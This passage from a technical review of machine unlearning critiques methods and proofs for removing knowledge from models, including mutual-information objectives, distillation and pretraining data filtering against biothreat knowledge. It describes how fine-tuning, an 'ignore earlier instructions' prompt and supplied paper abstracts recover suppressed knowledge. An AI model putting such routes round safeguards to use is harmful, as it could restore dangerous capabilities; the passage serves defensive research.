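where $m$ is a particular unlearned model, $a$ a particular retrained one, and $x'$ a random image within distance $\tau$ of $x$. If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 50, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still has some knowledge of the image.

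In the experiments, the classifiers had to forget half the images of one class. On a small dataset, a classifier treated with NTK, a method with a formal guarantee, misclassified 7.0% of the forgotten images, close to the retrained model's 8.3%, but its residual knowledge stayed above 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a noise level of about 0.03.

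The paper also has a theorem about such disagreements, but it overstates the result by calling them "inevitable". The theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability it guarantees for a disagreement near a given image is at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, or about 1 in 32,000 for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The experiments don't contradict the certificate either, because recognising a particular noisy image is a property of the model, so the inequality for $U$ and $R$ covers it on average over the randomness of training.

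The ratio needs a control too. Suppose one retrained model recognises 50 noisy copies of one image and 100 of another, while a second retrained model does the reverse. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25 whichever model's count is the numerator. Each model would seem to have residual knowledge that the other lacks, although neither trained on the images. Hsu and colleagues average the ratios in this way and set the retrained model's own score to exactly 1, which is correct only when they compare it with itself. Comparing two separately retrained models would show how much of the excess over 1 is due to chance.

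Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to misclassify noisy copies of forgotten images. It keeps the ratio near 1 for very small amounts of noise and pushes it lower for larger ones. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, but it can be the kind of overshoot that MUSE penalises. They leave the extension to language models open. The nearest equivalent to a noisy image there would be a slightly reworded question about a forgotten fact.

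### Training objectives that limit mutual information

If proofs about weights are out of reach for large models, a developer might build a limit on information into the training objective. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forgetting-MarI* and describe the result as provable unlearning. They average the model's next-token probabilities over the retain set, and again over the retain and forget sets together. Then they pick one of the two averages by a fair coin toss and draw a token from it. The objective penalises the mutual information between the token and the coin toss. It also penalises any drift from the original model's average on the retain set.

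If the mutual information is 0.01 bits, for example, anyone who sees the token can identify the coin toss at most about 56% of the time. But this limit applies only to one token drawn from the model's average output on a set. Suppose the forget set says that Ann was born in 1948 and Bob in 1952, and the retain set says, in the same words, that Carl was born in 1948 and Dana in 1952. A model that gives the right year every time for all four people puts equal weight on the two years in both averages, so the mutual information is zero even though no knowledge has been removed.

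Xu and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A test for signs that a model was trained on a text gave similar results for the unlearned GPT-2 model and for one never fine-tuned on the forget set. In a separate experiment, they used the method to remove the sentences about Hermione in a Harry Potter book from GPT-2. The model then predicted 16.2% of the tokens in those sentences correctly, compared with 36.3% in another book from the series that it had not been fine-tuned on. A model never fine-tuned on the Hermione sentences should do about equally well on both, so the low score is probably overshoot too. The theorems cover only the model's output probabilities, so they put no limit on what the weights hold.

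*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents D2F, a method that aims to remove the sensitive facts from a model's answers and keep the rest. D2F uses a second language model to list the facts in each answer and write a version without the sensitive ones, then trains the original model to prefer that version. On TOFU's privacy questions, the reported mutual information between the answers and the sensitive facts fell from 0.92 to 0.18. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced it further, to 0.06 and 0.09, but they also destroyed most of the harmless information, which D2F largely preserved. The paper gives neither units nor an estimation method for these figures, so they are hard to compare with leakage in bits.

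Cong and colleagues also state that the training reduces an upper bound on the information in the answers. The bound, which is the average divergence between answers that leak and answers that do not, is correct. But the last step of the proof doesn't follow, because both kinds of answer come from fixed sources, and training a model to tell them apart doesn't bring the sources closer together. Even a valid proof would be about the model's answers, not whether the model still has the knowledge. The paper's robustness tests cover jailbreaks and questions spread over several turns, but not further training.

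### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, shows why limits on outputs are not enough to show that knowledge is gone. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's in both languages, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean completely. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

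A model with random initial weights that was trained to match the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore hold very different amounts of suppressed knowledge, depending on the weights they started from.

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, then trained a fresh model on the teacher's outputs, which is called distillation. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU did less well in arithmetic, where it had also damaged addition and subtraction.

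A new student model's random weights contain nothing about the suppressed facts, so it can learn them only from the teacher's outputs and the text used for distillation. The data-processing inequality therefore limits leakage to the information in those two sources, though that limit isn't necessarily low. If the teacher gives the right year a probability of 2% and every other year 1%, a student that copies those probabilities also learns to rank the right year first. The text used for distillation may also state the fact.

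Distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as training one. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and then repairs them by distillation. It starts the student from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, for no damage, to 1, for a complete restart. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation and with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP. When $\alpha$ is below 1, however, the student still inherits part of the old weights, and the upper bound no longer applies. The evidence is then only that relearning attacks failed, mostly on very small models.

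Some later work on distillation uses tests other than relearning. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a teacher model prompted to avoid a subject. When a new prompt told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score on Harry Potter questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, but the distilled model's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is good evidence that the distilled model resists this kind of prompt, but the bilingual model in Lee and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to infer that the knowledge was removed.

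### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning the knowledge in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter finds documents that contain two or more terms drawn from WMDP's forget set, and a small classifier then selects which of these to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes all documents with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

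The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best available fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles activations for harmful text much as RMU does, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

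These models show how slowly a model learns this material when it has seen little of it before, a control that most WMDP experiments lack. The paper also gives two reasons to distrust the usual scores, one of which is that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. With 46% as the prior instead of 25%, Zephyr-7B's min-entropy leakage before unlearning falls from 1.37 bits to 0.49, and its leakage after RMU and training on five forget-set examples falls from 1.32 bits to 0.44. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor the paper that reported the Zephyr-7B accuracies makes this conversion.

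The other reason comes from an attempt to teach models false biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with deliberate errors, then trained filtered models on the result. The models' scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting hints in the questions. They therefore added a set of 868 questions that excludes those other models could answer from the options alone, and a test that scores each answer separately, on which the filtered models scored at chance.

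Filtering gives an upper bound only if the filter catches every document that states a fact, so that the weights can depend on the fact only through documents that imply it. Nobody has proved that this filter catches everything, so the evidence for removal is a plausible account of how the models were made and the failure of unusually long attacks. Filtering also has to happen before training, when the developer may not know which knowledge will turn out to be dangerous.

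Unlearned models can often infer a missing fact from related ones, and neither filtering nor distillation prevents this kind of inference. Removing everything that supports the inference could also remove much of the model's useful knowledge of biology.

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using material that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right paper's abstract but not without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. However, an attacker who has the right paper could just read it, so the model may add little in such cases.
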